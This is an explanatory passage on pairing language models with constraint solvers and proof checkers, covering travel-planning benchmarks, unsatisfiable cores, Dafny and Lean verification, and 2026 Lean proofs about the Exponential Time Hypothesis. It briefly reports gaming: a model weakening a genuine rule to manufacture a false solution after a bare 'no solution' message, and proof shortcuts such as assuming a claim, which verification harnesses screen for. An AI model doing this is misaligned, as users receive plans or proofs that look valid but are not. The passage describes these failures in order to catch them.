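Changing the numbers and solving again can expose errors that don't show up with the original numbers. The table compares three versions of the day trip. The reversed version requires the traveller to spend at least the full budget, instead of no more than the budget.

| Budget | Correct | Budget missing | Budget reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| €60 | 11 | 11 | 11 |
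| €50 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| €70 | 11 | 11 | no plan |
| €0 | 2 | 11 | 11 |

All three versions give the same answer at €60. Raising the budget to €70 exposes the reversed constraint, because extra money should never make a plan impossible. The missing constraint is harder to catch, because the score stays at 11 whatever the budget, and a correct version would behave the same way if money were plentiful.

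Li and Hai (2026), in *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models*, turned this idea into a set of tests that a correct formulation always passes, provided the tests have the right role for each number, such as a limit or a cost. The tests flagged none of 326 correct formulations. The researchers then introduced thousands of single errors and measured how many the tests caught, with and without a correct formulation for reference:

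| Error | Caught with a reference | Caught without one |
|---|---|---|
| Constraint reversed | 73.3% | 49.6% |
| Constraint missing | 42.9% | 0% |
| Two limits swapped | 41.4% | 16.5% |
| Term missing from the objective | 44.2% | 19.9% |
| Maximising and minimising confused | 100% | 100% |

Of the faulty versions whose errors the tests could in principle detect, 23.8% still gave the correct value for the original numbers, so comparing answers would have missed them all. With a reference available, the tests caught 40.4% of these.

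The figure for missing constraints is zero because the tests can't catch them without the reference. The tests reduce a limit to zero, or raise a requirement very high, in a case where the correct problem would then have no solution, and the reference is needed to identify such a case. ReLoop, an earlier method, doesn't need the reference because it flags any constraint whose limit can change drastically without moving the answer by at least 5%. Li and Hai's version of ReLoop caught 86.8% of missing constraints but also flagged 54.9% of correct formulations.

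A simpler check would catch the missing budget in the day trip. Li and Hai's program first lists every number in the request, with its role, and then rejects any formulation that leaves one out, so it would reject one that never uses the €50. The check doesn't help with rules without numbers, such as "nothing outdoors if it rains".

A second language model can also look for errors. In a smaller test, DeepSeek-V4-flash, using a vote over five readings, caught 93.2% of the faulty formulations and wrongly flagged 11.7% of the correct ones, but it gives no proof of the errors it reports. Li and Hai suggest acting first on errors that their tests have proved and treating the model's other reports as advice.

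Small examples help reveal mistakes in constraints that link one decision to another. *Opt-Verifier* (2026) describes a common mistake in formulating the problem of which warehouses to open. Shipments from a warehouse must not exceed its capacity multiplied by y, which is 1 if the warehouse is open and 0 if it is closed. If the language model leaves out y, customers can receive goods from a closed warehouse. In a travel plan, the same mistake would let someone stay in a hotel without booking it. Such a plan is easy to spot when the example has only a few warehouses or hotels.

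Zhang and colleagues check whether the written mathematics and the code describe the same problem. Their program uses an SMT solver to look for a plan that one allows and the other forbids, or a pair of plans that the two rank differently. They tested this on 18,204 outputs from six sizes of Qwen2.5. The mathematics and code provably matched in only 43.2% of outputs before repairs, partly because many outputs contained no usable code. Repairs raised this to 88.2% and increased the share of correct final answers from 27.1% to 40.2%. After the repairs, the mathematics and code agreed but the answer was wrong in about 48% of outputs.

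The program can also check both against requirements extracted from the original text, which can reveal a constraint that both lack. If it cannot translate a requirement, it leaves that requirement undecided.

None of these checks can recover a rule that nobody wrote down. *TACIT* (Bouscary, Molinaro and colleagues, 2026) infers such rules from users' changes to a solver's plans. In its example, a factory makes motors and machines, and each machine needs one motor. The formulation omits this requirement, so the solver proposes three machines and no motors. The user changes the plan to two machines and two motors.

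That correction fits many possible rules, including a different profit for each product. In TACIT, a language model proposes rules that make practical sense, such as "at least as many motors as machines", and an optimiser fits any unknown numbers and checks each rule against the corrections. The optimiser can also derive a constraint from the corrections, which the language model then tries to generalise. TACIT recovered a formulation that led to the same decisions as the intended one in 78.9% of 38 test cases, compared with 60.5% for the best alternative. TACIT needs a user to notice and correct the bad plan, and may need several corrections to identify the right rule.

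## Using a constraint solver when a trip may be impossible

Some travel requests have no solution, perhaps because the hotels cost too much or no flight leaves on the right day. The traveller then needs to know which requirements conflict before deciding what to give up. An SMT solver can prove that no plan exists and return a set of requirements that cannot all be met.

### What an SMT solver decides

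An SMT (*satisfiability modulo theories*) solver takes constraints that can mix logic ("if we fly out, we can't drive our own car back") with arithmetic, and looks for values that meet all of them. It returns the values if it finds any, "unsatisfiable" if it proves none exist, or "unknown" if it stops without an answer.

Suppose a traveller has €300 for return flights and two nights in a hotel, and also wants to see a free museum. The cheapest room costs €120 a night and the cheapest flights cost €90. If h is the price of a night and f is the price of the flights, the constraints are:

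- budget: 2h + f ≤ 300
- hotel: h ≥ 120
- flights: f ≥ 90
- museum: the trip includes the museum

Two nights cost at least €240, and the flights bring the total to at least €330. The solver returns "unsatisfiable" and can also return an unsatisfiable core made up of the budget, hotel and flights. The museum is not in the core, so dropping it would not help, but raising the budget by €30 would.

The core does not show which constraint to change. The solver treats both the budget and the room price as inequalities, although the traveller can change only the budget.

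### Why a core need not be the smallest one

All four constraints together are also a core, because they cannot all hold. The solver Z3 returns the labelled constraints it used to prove impossibility, and these may include some that the proof did not need.

*Deletion filtering* is a simple way to shrink a core. *From Errors to Proofs* (Sarkar, 2026) uses it to help a language model repair its formalisations. The program removes one constraint at a time and reruns the solver. It leaves the constraint out if the remaining ones still conflict, and puts it back otherwise. In this example, removing the museum leaves the conflict in place, while removing any of the other three constraints makes the trip possible. The result is a *minimal* core, in which every constraint is necessary for the conflict.

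A minimal core can still be larger than another core of the same problem. Suppose the traveller also insists on a non-stop flight and on a particular airline, which has no non-stop flights on this route. Those two requirements form a core, but budget, hotel and flights remain a minimal core of three. Deletion filtering can return either core, depending on the order in which it removes constraints. Finding the smallest core can take far more solver runs.

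A core may reveal only one of several conflicts, which matters more to the traveller. After they raise the budget to €330, the solver will return "unsatisfiable" again because of the airline.

### The TravelPlanner benchmark

*TravelPlanner* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) contains 1,225 requests for trips within the United States, split into 45 for training, 180 for validation and 1,000 for testing. The trips last three, five or seven days and visit one, two or three cities. Easy requests set a budget for one person. Medium ones are for groups of two to eight and add a requirement about food or rooms. Hard ones combine three requirements, which can include a ban on flying or driving.

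The planner chooses from a fixed database of about 3.8 million flights, 9,552 restaurants, 5,303 attractions and 5,064 places to stay. A plan passes only if it meets every requirement in the request and eight common-sense rules. One of these rules is that the traveller must meet the accommodation's minimum stay.

Given all the relevant information, GPT-4-Turbo never repeated an attraction, but it stayed within budget in only 25–37% of plans, depending on the difficulty, and met the minimum-stay rule in 29–37%. Both rules depend on choices across the whole trip, so a model that chooses one item at a time can easily break them.

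Twenty graduate students wrote a valid plan for each request. Xie and colleagues then reset the budgets using the cost of those plans, because the original budgets might have been too generous. Every request therefore has at least one solution. If a sound solver finds one of them impossible, the formalisation must be wrong. The benchmark alone can't test how a system handles requests that really are impossible.

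### From a request to code, and back to the traveller

Hao and colleagues built a system that handles both cases:

1. A language model turns the request into written steps under nine headings, such as dates, flights and budget. Its prompt contains three worked examples. For a three-day trip to one city, the steps include two journeys, one on the first day and one on the last.
2. The model translates the steps into Python code. The code looks up flights, hotels and restaurants, and adds constraints with labels such as "valid accommodation index".
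3. The program runs the code, which calls Z3. If Z3 finds a solution, the system turns the values into an itinerary.
4. If Z3 returns "unsatisfiable", the program passes the labels in the core to the model.
5. The model looks up more information and suggests a change to the request.
6. The user can accept the suggestion, refuse it or state a preference. After any agreed change, the model edits the code and Z3 runs again.

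In one example, the core showed that the first journey had no valid flight. The model checked for flights from St. Petersburg to Rockford and found none. It then searched for cities with flights from St. Petersburg and suggested one as the new destination.

When a request names only a state, the code tries different combinations of cities and sets up a new solver problem for each. A core from one of these problems shows why that combination fails, but other cities in the state may still work.

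### Results on possible trips

Hao and colleagues published their results in 2024 and revised the paper in January 2025, so none of the models they tested is current. The best pass rate on the 1,000 test requests was 93.9%, with Claude 3 Opus writing the code. The table shows the paper's percentages for the 180 validation requests converted into numbers of plans.

| System | Correct plan | Wrong plan | No plan |
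|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 8 | 172 | 0 |
| o1-preview alone | 18 | 162 | 0 |
| Mistral-Large with Z3 | 120 | 10 | 50 |
| GPT-4 with Z3 | 168 | 3 | 9 |
| Claude 3 Opus with Z3 | 168 | 5 | 7 |

The pass rate was 10.0% for o1-preview alone and 93.3% for Claude 3 Opus with Z3. The best earlier result was 65%, from LLM-Modulo's propose-and-verify loop.

Mistral-Large translated requests much less accurately, and only about two thirds of them ended in a correct plan. But of the plans the system delivered, 92% were correct on the validation set and 97% on the test set. With o1-preview alone, nine out of ten plans were wrong, and nothing indicated which ones were correct. A wrong plan is worse than no plan, because a traveller may pay for a non-refundable flight before noticing the mistake, while a traveller without a plan can try again or ask a travel agent.

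Many translation errors result in no plan because they make the problem too strict or stop the code from running. Mistral-Large's main error was in translating requests for "no shared room". Its code looked for a room type called "not shared room", which no accommodation had, instead of excluding shared rooms. This error accounted for about half of the undelivered plans in the researchers' failure analysis. Leaving out a constraint, like the missing budget in the day trip, is more dangerous.

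The benefit depends on how the system describes its failure. In the shared-room case, it can truthfully say "I couldn't produce a plan", but "no such trip exists" would be false and might lead the traveller to change the dates unnecessarily.

Translation improved when the model first filled in a form with fixed fields, then wrote the steps from the form. The validation pass rate rose to 98.9% for GPT-4, 98.3% for Claude 3 Opus and 84.4% for Mistral-Large. Hao and colleagues left the form out of their main comparison because explaining its fields gives the model extra help in understanding the problem.

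With the form, GPT-4 and Z3 took about four minutes per request and cost $0.74 on average. Writing code took most of that time, and Z3 took only 38 seconds. Z3 reached its 30-minute limit on 1.3% of the 1,180 validation and test requests, and the program must not report those trips as impossible.

### Repairing impossible requests

To test repairs, Hao and colleagues wrote 39 impossible requests for international trips in Christmas week 2023, using flights from Google Flights. The obstacles were the budget, a demand for non-stop flights, the choice of airline and the type of attraction. Twelve requests had one obstacle and 27 had two to four. They also made 12 TravelPlanner requests impossible.

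Simulated users responded to the suggestions. One accepted all of them, and each of the others refused to change one thing, such as the budget or the destination. A repair succeeded if the system reached a feasible trip within 10 rounds, or 20 in the longer version. The table gives averages over all the simulated users.

| Version | 39 Christmas requests | 12 TravelPlanner requests |
|---|---|---|
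| Full system, 10 rounds | 78.6% | 85.0% |
| Full system, 20 rounds | 81.6% | 91.7% |
| Model does not see the core | 63.7% | 80.0% |
| Users answer only yes or no | 70.8% | 70.9% |
| No solver | 25.2% | 25.0% |

The gap between 78.6% and 25.2% overstates what the solver's proofs contribute. Without a solver, the model gave all its suggestions in a single round, because nothing could check whether the changed request worked. The full system needed several rounds, and had repaired 63.7% of the Christmas requests after three.

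Removing only the core is a fairer test of its value, and this lowered success on the Christmas requests by about 15 percentage points. The core raised success from 53.8% to 84.6% for users who insisted on their destinations, but it made almost no difference for those who would not raise their budget (59.0% with the core and 61.5% without).

These figures count feasible trips, even ones a real traveller would not want. Each simulated user objected to changes in only one part of the trip, so a user with a fixed budget might accept Kuala Lumpur instead of Paris.

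### When the translation causes the conflict

A request can also seem impossible because the model has added a constraint or made one too strict. If the program then prompts the model to fix its code, the model may remove the conflict by deleting a real requirement.

Sarkar studied this with 77 small problems, including seating plans, timetables and staff rosters. He used clingo, a solver for a different logical language. To compare two kinds of feedback, he gave the model either a bare message that no solution existed, or a minimal core and an instruction to leave the code unchanged if the constraints matched the problem.

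Fourteen of the problems really were impossible. DeepSeek-V3.2 produced false solutions to 11 of them with the bare message, but to only one with the core. In one problem, linked points needed different colours, but four points were all linked to each other and only three colours were available. After the bare message, the model weakened the rule and gave two linked points the same colour. With the core, it kept the rule, and the system correctly reported that no colouring existed.

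Sarkar attributes the improvement to the core, but the extra instruction may explain part of it. The repair loop also introduced the false solutions, because DeepSeek-V3.2 gave none when it answered directly without a solver. The other model, Gemma 4 31B, gave none with either kind of feedback.

On these small problems, Gemma handled 98.7% correctly when it reasoned step by step without a solver, and 89.6% when it used the solver and cores. Nearly all the difference came from the staff roster problems, where the model often miscoded rules that required counting. The solver's advantage is that it can prove a problem impossible or an answer optimal, provided the code represents the problem correctly.

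A traveller can often tell whether a conflict is real if the program shows the core in plain words. For example, someone who never asked for a five-star hotel would notice if the core listed one as a requirement.

### Prompts, new constraints and preferences

Hao and colleagues acknowledge that their prompts take time and care to write. Developers must supply example steps and matching code, and Mistral-Large needed more of both than the other models. The researchers tested how much the exact wording mattered by having GPT-4o paraphrase the prompts separately for each of the 180 validation requests. GPT-4's pass rate fell from 93.3% to 86.7%, so the wording had some effect, but the method did not depend on the exact phrasing.

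They also tried four new kinds of task, with 25 problems of each, giving the model one travel example and a short description of the new problem. GPT-4o and the solver found the best answer in 92% of block-picking problems, 92% of task-allocation problems, 100% of route problems and 72% of warehouse problems. In three warehouse problems, the code confused a station's number with its position in a list, so the solver minimised the wrong distances and returned a poor route.

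In *Planning Anything with Rigor*, Hao, Zhang and Fan (2024) removed the task-specific examples. Their system, LLMFP, has the model define the goal, decisions and constraints, describe each variable in a structured file, and then write the solver code. LLMFP also prompts the model to consider how each pair of decisions might be related, which helps it find unstated rules. For a coffee company, one such rule is that a roastery can't ship more coffee than it has roasted.

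Across nine tasks, LLMFP found the best plan in 83.7% of cases with GPT-4o and 86.8% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with about 46% for o1-preview planning directly. This largely answers the objection about hand-made examples. But the model also assesses and corrects its own formalisation, and it may approve one that does not match the problem.

Another criticism is that many travel systems support only the constraints their developers anticipated. *CRAFT* (2026), which describes a system for planning routes, makes this criticism of programs in which the model only fills in a form. Hao and colleagues partly avoid this limitation by having the model write code. They added rules on airlines, non-stop flights and types of attraction with a few lines of description and no new examples. However, generated code can omit a rule that a developer would have built in.

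Preferences such as "somewhere lively but not too touristy" are harder to handle because they have no obvious formula, and a solver that accepts any feasible plan may not return a pleasant one. *LLMAP* (2025) found that routes planned with an SMT approach tended to go straight from start to finish and skip the places to visit, because a trip without stops breaks fewer rules. When the researchers also required the stops, the routes broke rules about how the stops depend on each other. A sound solver cannot return a plan that breaks a mandatory constraint, so those rules must have been missing from the formalisation, wrongly coded or optional.

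Optional constraints can represent some preferences. In *maximum satisfiability*, or MaxSAT, each optional constraint has a weight, and the solver meets all the mandatory constraints while maximising the total weight of the optional ones it satisfies. If a museum has weight 3 and a sea view has weight 2, and the traveller can't have both, the solver chooses the museum. *Reliable Reasoning with Large Language Models via Preference-Based Maximum Satisfiability* (2026) combines language models with solvers of this kind. Someone still has to choose the weights, and the plan is best only according to those weights.

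A test that checks only constraints can't measure these qualities. *TripTailor* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) criticizes earlier travel benchmarks for this limitation and compares generated plans with real itineraries.

### SMT or linear programming?

The €300 example uses only linear constraints, so a linear-programming solver could also prove that the trip is impossible. Doubling the hotel constraint and adding the flight constraint gives 2h + f ≥ 330, which contradicts the budget. The multipliers form a certificate, as they did for the best day trip. Many linear-programming solvers can also list a minimal set of conflicting constraints.

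SMT is convenient when a trip has many logical rules, such as "take either a taxi or a flight, and never combine your own car with either". A mixed-integer programme can also express these rules, but the developer or model must first turn them into inequalities. Mixed-integer solvers are usually better for finding the cheapest trip. Z3 can optimise as well, but Hao and colleagues expect a mixed-integer solver to be faster when the constraints and goal are all linear.

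The published times don't show whether a mixed-integer solver or Z3 is faster for travel planning. Ju and colleagues' system spent about 0.6 seconds in its mixed-integer solver, but it planned only flights and hotels. Z3 took 38 seconds on TravelPlanner trips, which also include restaurants and attractions.

### Newer systems and changed plans

Research since 2025 has moved towards personal preferences and trips that change. Shao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Personal Travel Solver*, combine a language model with a solver to handle preferences that users state or only imply. *ATLAS* (2025) treats travel planning as a set of constraints that can change during a conversation, so the final plan must meet the latest constraints.

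Some researchers avoid exact solvers. *Embark Now* (2026) plans several days in one city with a language model and a heuristic search. In *Decoupled Travel Planning with Behavior Forest*, Yuan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) object that solvers need precise, complete constraints and that problems often have to be reformulated repeatedly. Their system plans transport, food, attractions and lodging separately, with a language model making the choices. It then checks shared limits such as the budget, and tries new combinations if the parts don't fit. They report a 6.67% improvement over earlier methods on TravelPlanner. But as with LLM-Modulo, a failed search doesn't prove that no trip exists.

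Researchers can test a solver on both possible and impossible trips by cancelling parts of existing itineraries. In *Replan, Repair, or Edit?*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took 500 accepted itineraries and made a flight, hotel or attraction unavailable in each. A valid new plan existed in 375 cases. In the other 125, the traveller required a hotel that was no longer available, so the correct response was to report the conflict.

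The developers wrote the constraints for their solver-based system by hand, and the language model only extracts the traveller's requirements. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, the system gave a correct result in 97.0% of cases and took about five seconds on average. It reported all 125 conflicts correctly, but with DeepSeek V4 Flash it reported only 68.0% of them correctly. The researchers don't explain the difference. DeepSeek may have left the required hotel out of the extracted requirements, which would let the solver find a trip without it.

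The system checks at most 25 combinations of flights, hotels and attractions, so its refusals show that it detected the missing hotel, but they don't prove in general that no trip exists.

The solver also changed much more of the trip than necessary. Its successful new plans kept about 65% of the original bookings and activities and made between six and seven changes on average. A conventional repair program without a language model kept about 93% and made one change, with nearly the same success rate (96.8%). The solver's constraints did not include staying close to the accepted plan, so it could replace a hotel that was still available.

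When two or three bookings failed at once, the solver-based system with Gemini repaired 93.0% of 200 trips, and the conventional program repaired 89.0%. The conventional program still kept far more of each trip, but it reached its five-minute limit in 12 cases.

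## Writing code and proofs that a formal verifier accepts

A program has to work on every input it might receive, and nobody can test them all. A formal verifier can cover every input by proving that the code meets its specification, but it usually needs hints for the proof, and these have traditionally taken experts much longer to write than the code. Language models can now write both the code and the hints. The proof still doesn't show that the specification correctly describes what the program is meant to do.

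### A small function with its specification

Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier. This Dafny method returns the largest number in a list:

```
method Largest(a: seq<int>) returns (m: int)
  requires |a| > 0
  ensures m in a
  ensures forall k :: 0 <= k < |a| ==> a[k] <= m
{
  m := a[0];
  var i := 1;
  while i < |a|
    invariant 1 <= i <= |a|
    invariant m in a
    invariant forall k :: 0 <= k < i ==> a[k] <= m
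  {
    if a[i] > m { m := a[i]; }
    i := i + 1;
  }
}
```

Here |a| is the length of the list, a[k] is the item at position k, counting from 0, and the arrow ==> means "implies".

The line that starts with "requires" is a *precondition*, which the calling code must guarantee. Here, the list must not be empty. Without this line, a[0] might not exist, and Dafny would reject the method.

The "ensures" lines are *postconditions*, conditions that must hold when the method finishes. The result must be in the list, and no item may be larger than it. Both conditions are needed, because a method could meet the first by always returning the first item, or the second by returning some enormous number.

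The "invariant" lines help with the proof. In *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations*, Faria, Trigo and colleagues (2026) define a *loop invariant* as a condition that holds when the loop starts and after each pass, and that is strong enough to imply the postcondition when the loop ends. The last invariant above is that m is at least as large as each of the first i items. For the list 3, 7, 5, m is 3 when i is 1, and 7 when i is 2 or 3.

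### Turning the code into questions for a solver

Dafny doesn't run the loop, because it can't know how long the list will be. For the last invariant, it has to prove three conditions:

1. **At the start**, i is 1 and m is a[0], so the first item is no larger than m.
2. **During a pass**, if m is at least as large as the first i items, then after comparing m with the next item and keeping the larger one, m is at least as large as the first i + 1 items.
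3. **At the end**, the invariant gives the postcondition.

Dafny passes each condition to the SMT solver Z3 as a search for a counterexample. For the last one, Z3 looks for values that meet all of these constraints:

- 1 ≤ i ≤ |a|
- i ≥ |a|, because the loop has stopped
- each of the first i items is at most m
- some item in the list is greater than m

The first two constraints force i to equal |a|. The third then covers the whole list and contradicts the fourth, so Z3 returns "unsatisfiable", which means no counterexample exists. Dafny also proves that the method never reads past the end of the list, and that the loop stops, because |a| − i gets smaller on every pass.

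Verus does the same for programs in Rust, a language that programmers use for operating systems and other software that has to be fast.

### What happens when the invariant is missing

If the programmer deletes the last invariant, the method still returns the right answer for every list, but Dafny rejects it with the error "a postcondition could not be proved on this return path" and points to the second postcondition.

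Dafny analyses the loop body once, for an arbitrary iteration. After the loop, it can use only the remaining invariants and the fact that the loop has stopped. Those facts allow a state that the real loop never reaches, in which the list is [3, 7], i is 2 and m is 3, so m is not the largest item.

Dafny is designed to be sound, but it is not complete, so it rejects correct code that lacks the right hints. If the programmer had instead written "<" for ">" in the comparison, Dafny would report that the loop does not maintain the last invariant. Whoever reads the error has to work out whether to change the code or the hints.

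### The same function in Lean

In Lean, a program usually computes the largest item in a list by recursion. If the list has one item, the answer is that item. If the list is longer, the answer is the larger of the first item and the largest of the rest.

The proof that no item exceeds the answer follows the same structure. In a list with one item, that item is the answer. In a longer list, the answer is the larger of the first item and the largest of the rest, so the first item can't exceed it. By the same theorem for the shorter list, no other item exceeds the largest of the rest, so no other item exceeds the answer either.

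People and models write such proofs with *tactics*, commands such as "use induction on this list" or "simplify both sides". Lean expands the tactics into a *proof term*, a record of every inference, and the kernel checks that record. Even a long, complicated or faulty tactic can't make a false proof pass, because the kernel rejects any term that doesn't prove the theorem. Some tactics also search for missing steps, so the person or model writing the proof doesn't have to spell out every inference.

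The kernel itself can contain errors, so Lean's developers recommend exporting important proofs and running them through several independent checkers (Breitner, 2026, *Riemann con leche*). During 2026, AI models became very good at finding bugs in such programs. In response, Breitner wrote con-leche, a formally verified Lean checker.

### Repairing a rejected attempt

Models often fail on the first attempt, so most systems use a propose-and-verify loop like LLM-Modulo's. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, used this procedure:

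1. The program gives the model a specification with blanks for the code and the proof.
2. The model fills in the blanks.
3. The program looks for shortcuts that would bypass the proof, such as an instruction to assume a claim, and then runs the verifier.
4. If either check fails, the model receives the error messages and tries again. On most tasks, it gets five attempts in total.

The model may change the code as well as the proof, since a simpler program is often easier to verify. In the largest-number example, the error points to the postcondition that Dafny couldn't prove, which suggests adding an invariant about the items already seen.

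Faria and colleagues measured how much these messages help. They removed all the annotations from 110 small Dafny programs, leaving the code, a description in ordinary language and some tests. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 then tried to supply everything the verifier needed, including the preconditions and postconditions, which the tests helped to check. In each round, the system kept the better of the two models' results.

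| Method | Programs verified |
|---|---|
| One attempt | 50.9% |
| Up to five fresh attempts, without error messages | 57.3% |
| One attempt and up to eight repairs, with error messages | 98.2% |

The repair loop had more attempts, but that probably explains little of the difference, because four extra fresh attempts added only 6.4 percentage points. The models kept failing on the same problems, as with GPT-4's graph colouring.

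The error messages contained information that would have been hard to guess. More than half of the programs needed extra hints, and which hints they needed depends on how the verifier searches for a proof. One test required Dafny to prove that a method reports 10 as not prime. Dafny needed the line "assert 10 % 2 == 0", which says that 10 divides evenly by 2. This is obvious to a person, but the solver may not try 2 as a divisor.

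Repairs also leave unnecessary hints behind, because models tend to keep adding them until the program passes. Faria and colleagues wrote a clean-up program that removes pieces of the annotations one at a time and restores a piece if the verifier then fails or takes longer.

### The vericoding benchmark

Bursuc and colleagues use *vericoding* to mean writing code together with a proof that it meets a formal specification. Their benchmark, published in September 2025, contains 12,504 specifications: 3,029 for Dafny, 2,334 for Verus and 7,141 for Lean. In one task, the model has to write code that adds two binary numbers stored as lists of 0s and 1s. The specification requires the result to be another such list whose value equals the sum of the two inputs.

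They tested nine models on more than 2,000 tasks in each language:

| | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 30.9% (GPT-5) | 17.9% (GPT-5) |
| Solved by at least one of the nine | 82.2% | 44.3% | 26.8% |
| Large-number arithmetic only, at least one of the nine | 48.4% | 4.8% | 12.9% |

The headline figures of 82%, 44% and 27% come from the middle row. With a single model, the success rate would have been 9 to 15 percentage points lower. A "success" may also prove less than it seems to. In a sample of accepted programs, the researchers judged about 9% of the specifications too weak and another 15% badly translated from another language.

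#### Why the languages differ

Dafny's solver fills in most of the proof, so the model only has to supply the main ideas. Dafny's whole numbers also have no size limit. Verus checks Rust code, which stores numbers in a fixed amount of memory, so it has to confirm that no calculation produces a number too large to fit. A function that averages two numbers by adding them and halving the sum can pass in Dafny, but in Verus the model has to prove that the sum fits or calculate the average another way. Verus is also newer, so models have seen fewer examples of it.

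Bursuc and colleagues mostly blame the models' Lean results on their training, which covered far more mathematical theorems than proofs about code. The test conditions may also have contributed, because a person writing a Lean proof can see what remains to be proved after every step, while the models usually received this information only five times per task.

A set of 603 specifications in a style that relied on a new Lean feature also lowered the Lean result. The nine models together solved only 7.6% of them, and without that set the combined Lean figure would be about 33%. Differences between the languages therefore explain only part of the gap. The specifications were also not always equivalent after translation.

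Models generally had little trouble writing the code but failed more often on the proof, especially when the code was long. Adding a plain-language description did not improve results on the roughly 157 tasks where the researchers tried it, perhaps because the formal specification already contained everything the verifier would check.

#### How fast the scores have risen

Verifying existing code is an easier task, since the model adds only the hints. On DafnyBench, a set of 782 such programs, the best result rose from 68% in June 2024 to 96% in the study by Bursuc and colleagues. The 96% again combines several models. A fairer comparison uses single models, which rose from 68% for Claude 3 Opus to 89% for Claude Opus 4.1.

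The 98.2% from January 2026 is higher still, though the two studies used different programs, and Faria and colleagues allowed more repairs. Their models also had to write the specification, which makes the result more impressive, but the programs averaged only about 23 lines of code. Performance in Lean has probably changed the most since 2025. We can infer little about current models from a score of 27% on short programs, since in 2026 they wrote Lean proofs of famous open problems in mathematics.

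### Searching for a proof one step at a time

Proof assistants solve the main problem with searching over reasoning steps, which is that an unreliable evaluator can lead the search to a wrong answer. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof used the proof assistant Lean to check its proofs, and it solved three of the six problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad after people had translated them into Lean.

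In this kind of search, a position is a list of goals that remain to be proved, and a move is a tactic. Suppose the theorem is that n² + n is even for every whole number n from 0 upwards. The model might suggest induction, which replaces the original goal with two new ones:

- 0² + 0 is even.
- If n² + n is even, then (n + 1)² + (n + 1) is even.

Lean can close the first goal by calculation. For the second, the model might generate a tactic that rewrites the expression as (n² + n) + 2(n + 1), which is the sum of two even numbers. When no goals remain, the tactics along that path form a complete proof, and the kernel checks it.

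The model might also have suggested a different first step, such as treating odd and even n separately. Only one first step has to work, but the search must prove every goal that step creates. A position with nine easy goals and one impossible goal therefore can't lead to a proof, so a good search program scores each position by its hardest goal.

A trained network guides the tree search, as in board games. Lean updates the proof state exactly and rejects any tactic that does not apply, so a poor network can't make it accept an invalid proof.

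The network can then train on successful proofs, but it learns nothing from a problem it never solves. For each of the hardest problems, AlphaProof generated many variations, some of them easier, and trained on those before returning to the original.

Later systems improved quickly. Bursuc and colleagues cite ByteDance's Seed-Prover, which by August 2025 had proved 78.1% of a set of past Olympiad problems. With a separate geometry program, it solved five of the six problems from the 2025 Olympiad. It also proved 99.6% of the problems in MiniF2F, an older set of school and competition problems on which the best score in mid-2024 was about 50%.

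### Finding the argument first and formalising it later

By the summer of 2026, models were also working in the opposite order. In OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, an internal model first found arguments for ten research problems, using tokens that would cost about $2,000 at the company's prices. People then prepared the papers with the model's help, and finally the model translated each argument into Lean. According to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, the Lean project's records show a running time of one week.

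Writing a proof in prose before formalizing it in Lean probably suits language models because far more mathematics exists in prose than in Lean. But Lean then can't guide the original search, and each result has two proofs, which may differ.

OpenAI formalised its 166-page proof about the equations of fluid flow in 17 hours. *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026) estimates that doing this by hand would have taken 132,800 hours. The estimate uses an old rule of thumb of 40 hours for each page of an undergraduate textbook, and assumes that a page of research takes 20 times as long. The factor of 20 is a guess, but even without it the estimate would be more than 6,600 hours.

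In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with some Lean code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reports that three papers have since been retracted because of a sign error, and that none of the three had Lean code. This is encouraging but weak evidence for Lean, because if errors were equally common in both groups and the three papers were independent, all three would lack Lean code about 17% of the time. The post also warns that AI-written Lean code needs several further tests before anyone relies on it.

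### How a Lean proof refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis

In June 2026, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow complained on his blog, Computational Complexity (2026), that he couldn't get an AI to give him a full Lean proof of even a trivial fact: if a fast algorithm can answer a yes-or-no question, another fast algorithm can answer the opposite question by running the first and swapping its answers. A few months later, on 26 October, OpenAI and Anthropic both published Lean proofs that the Exponential Time Hypothesis is false.

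The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, a version of the problem that SAT solvers handle. Given a list of conditions on n true-or-false variables, the task is to decide whether some assignment of values meets them all. Each condition involves three variables, as in "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". Trying every assignment takes 2ⁿ steps. Cleverer methods reduce the exponent to a fraction of n. The hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999, is that this fraction can't shrink towards zero, meaning that for some fixed c > 0, every algorithm needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case.

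OpenAI's algorithm takes roughly the following number of steps, as Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026):

2^O(n × log log n / √log n)

The O stands for an unknown constant factor. The Lean proof covers a slightly slower running time, with (log log n)² in place of log log n. Dividing each exponent by n shows why both refute the hypothesis. The table leaves out the constant and uses logarithms to base 2:

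| log n | Exponent per variable, written paper | Exponent per variable, Lean proof |
|---|---|---|
| 2¹⁰ (about a thousand) | 0.31 | 3.1 |
| 2²⁰ (about a million) | 0.020 | 0.39 |
| 2³⁰ (about a billion) | 0.0009 | 0.027 |

Both columns shrink towards zero, so they eventually fall below any fixed c. But in the first row, n is already 2¹⁰²⁴, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

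The algorithm has no practical use at present and will not speed up the solvers that check software or plan trips. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that it tries every assignment unless the input has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, which no computer could store.

The effect on theory is much larger. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) cites Anthropic's count of more than 800 papers that assume the hypothesis or a stronger version. Many of them show that some other problem has no fast algorithm if the hypothesis is true. Those conclusions lose their support, though they may still be right. Fortnow also notes that the new algorithm doesn't help with every hard problem. Translating the travelling salesman problem into 3-SAT, for example, adds so many variables that the new algorithm gives no speedup.

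### What readers still had to do

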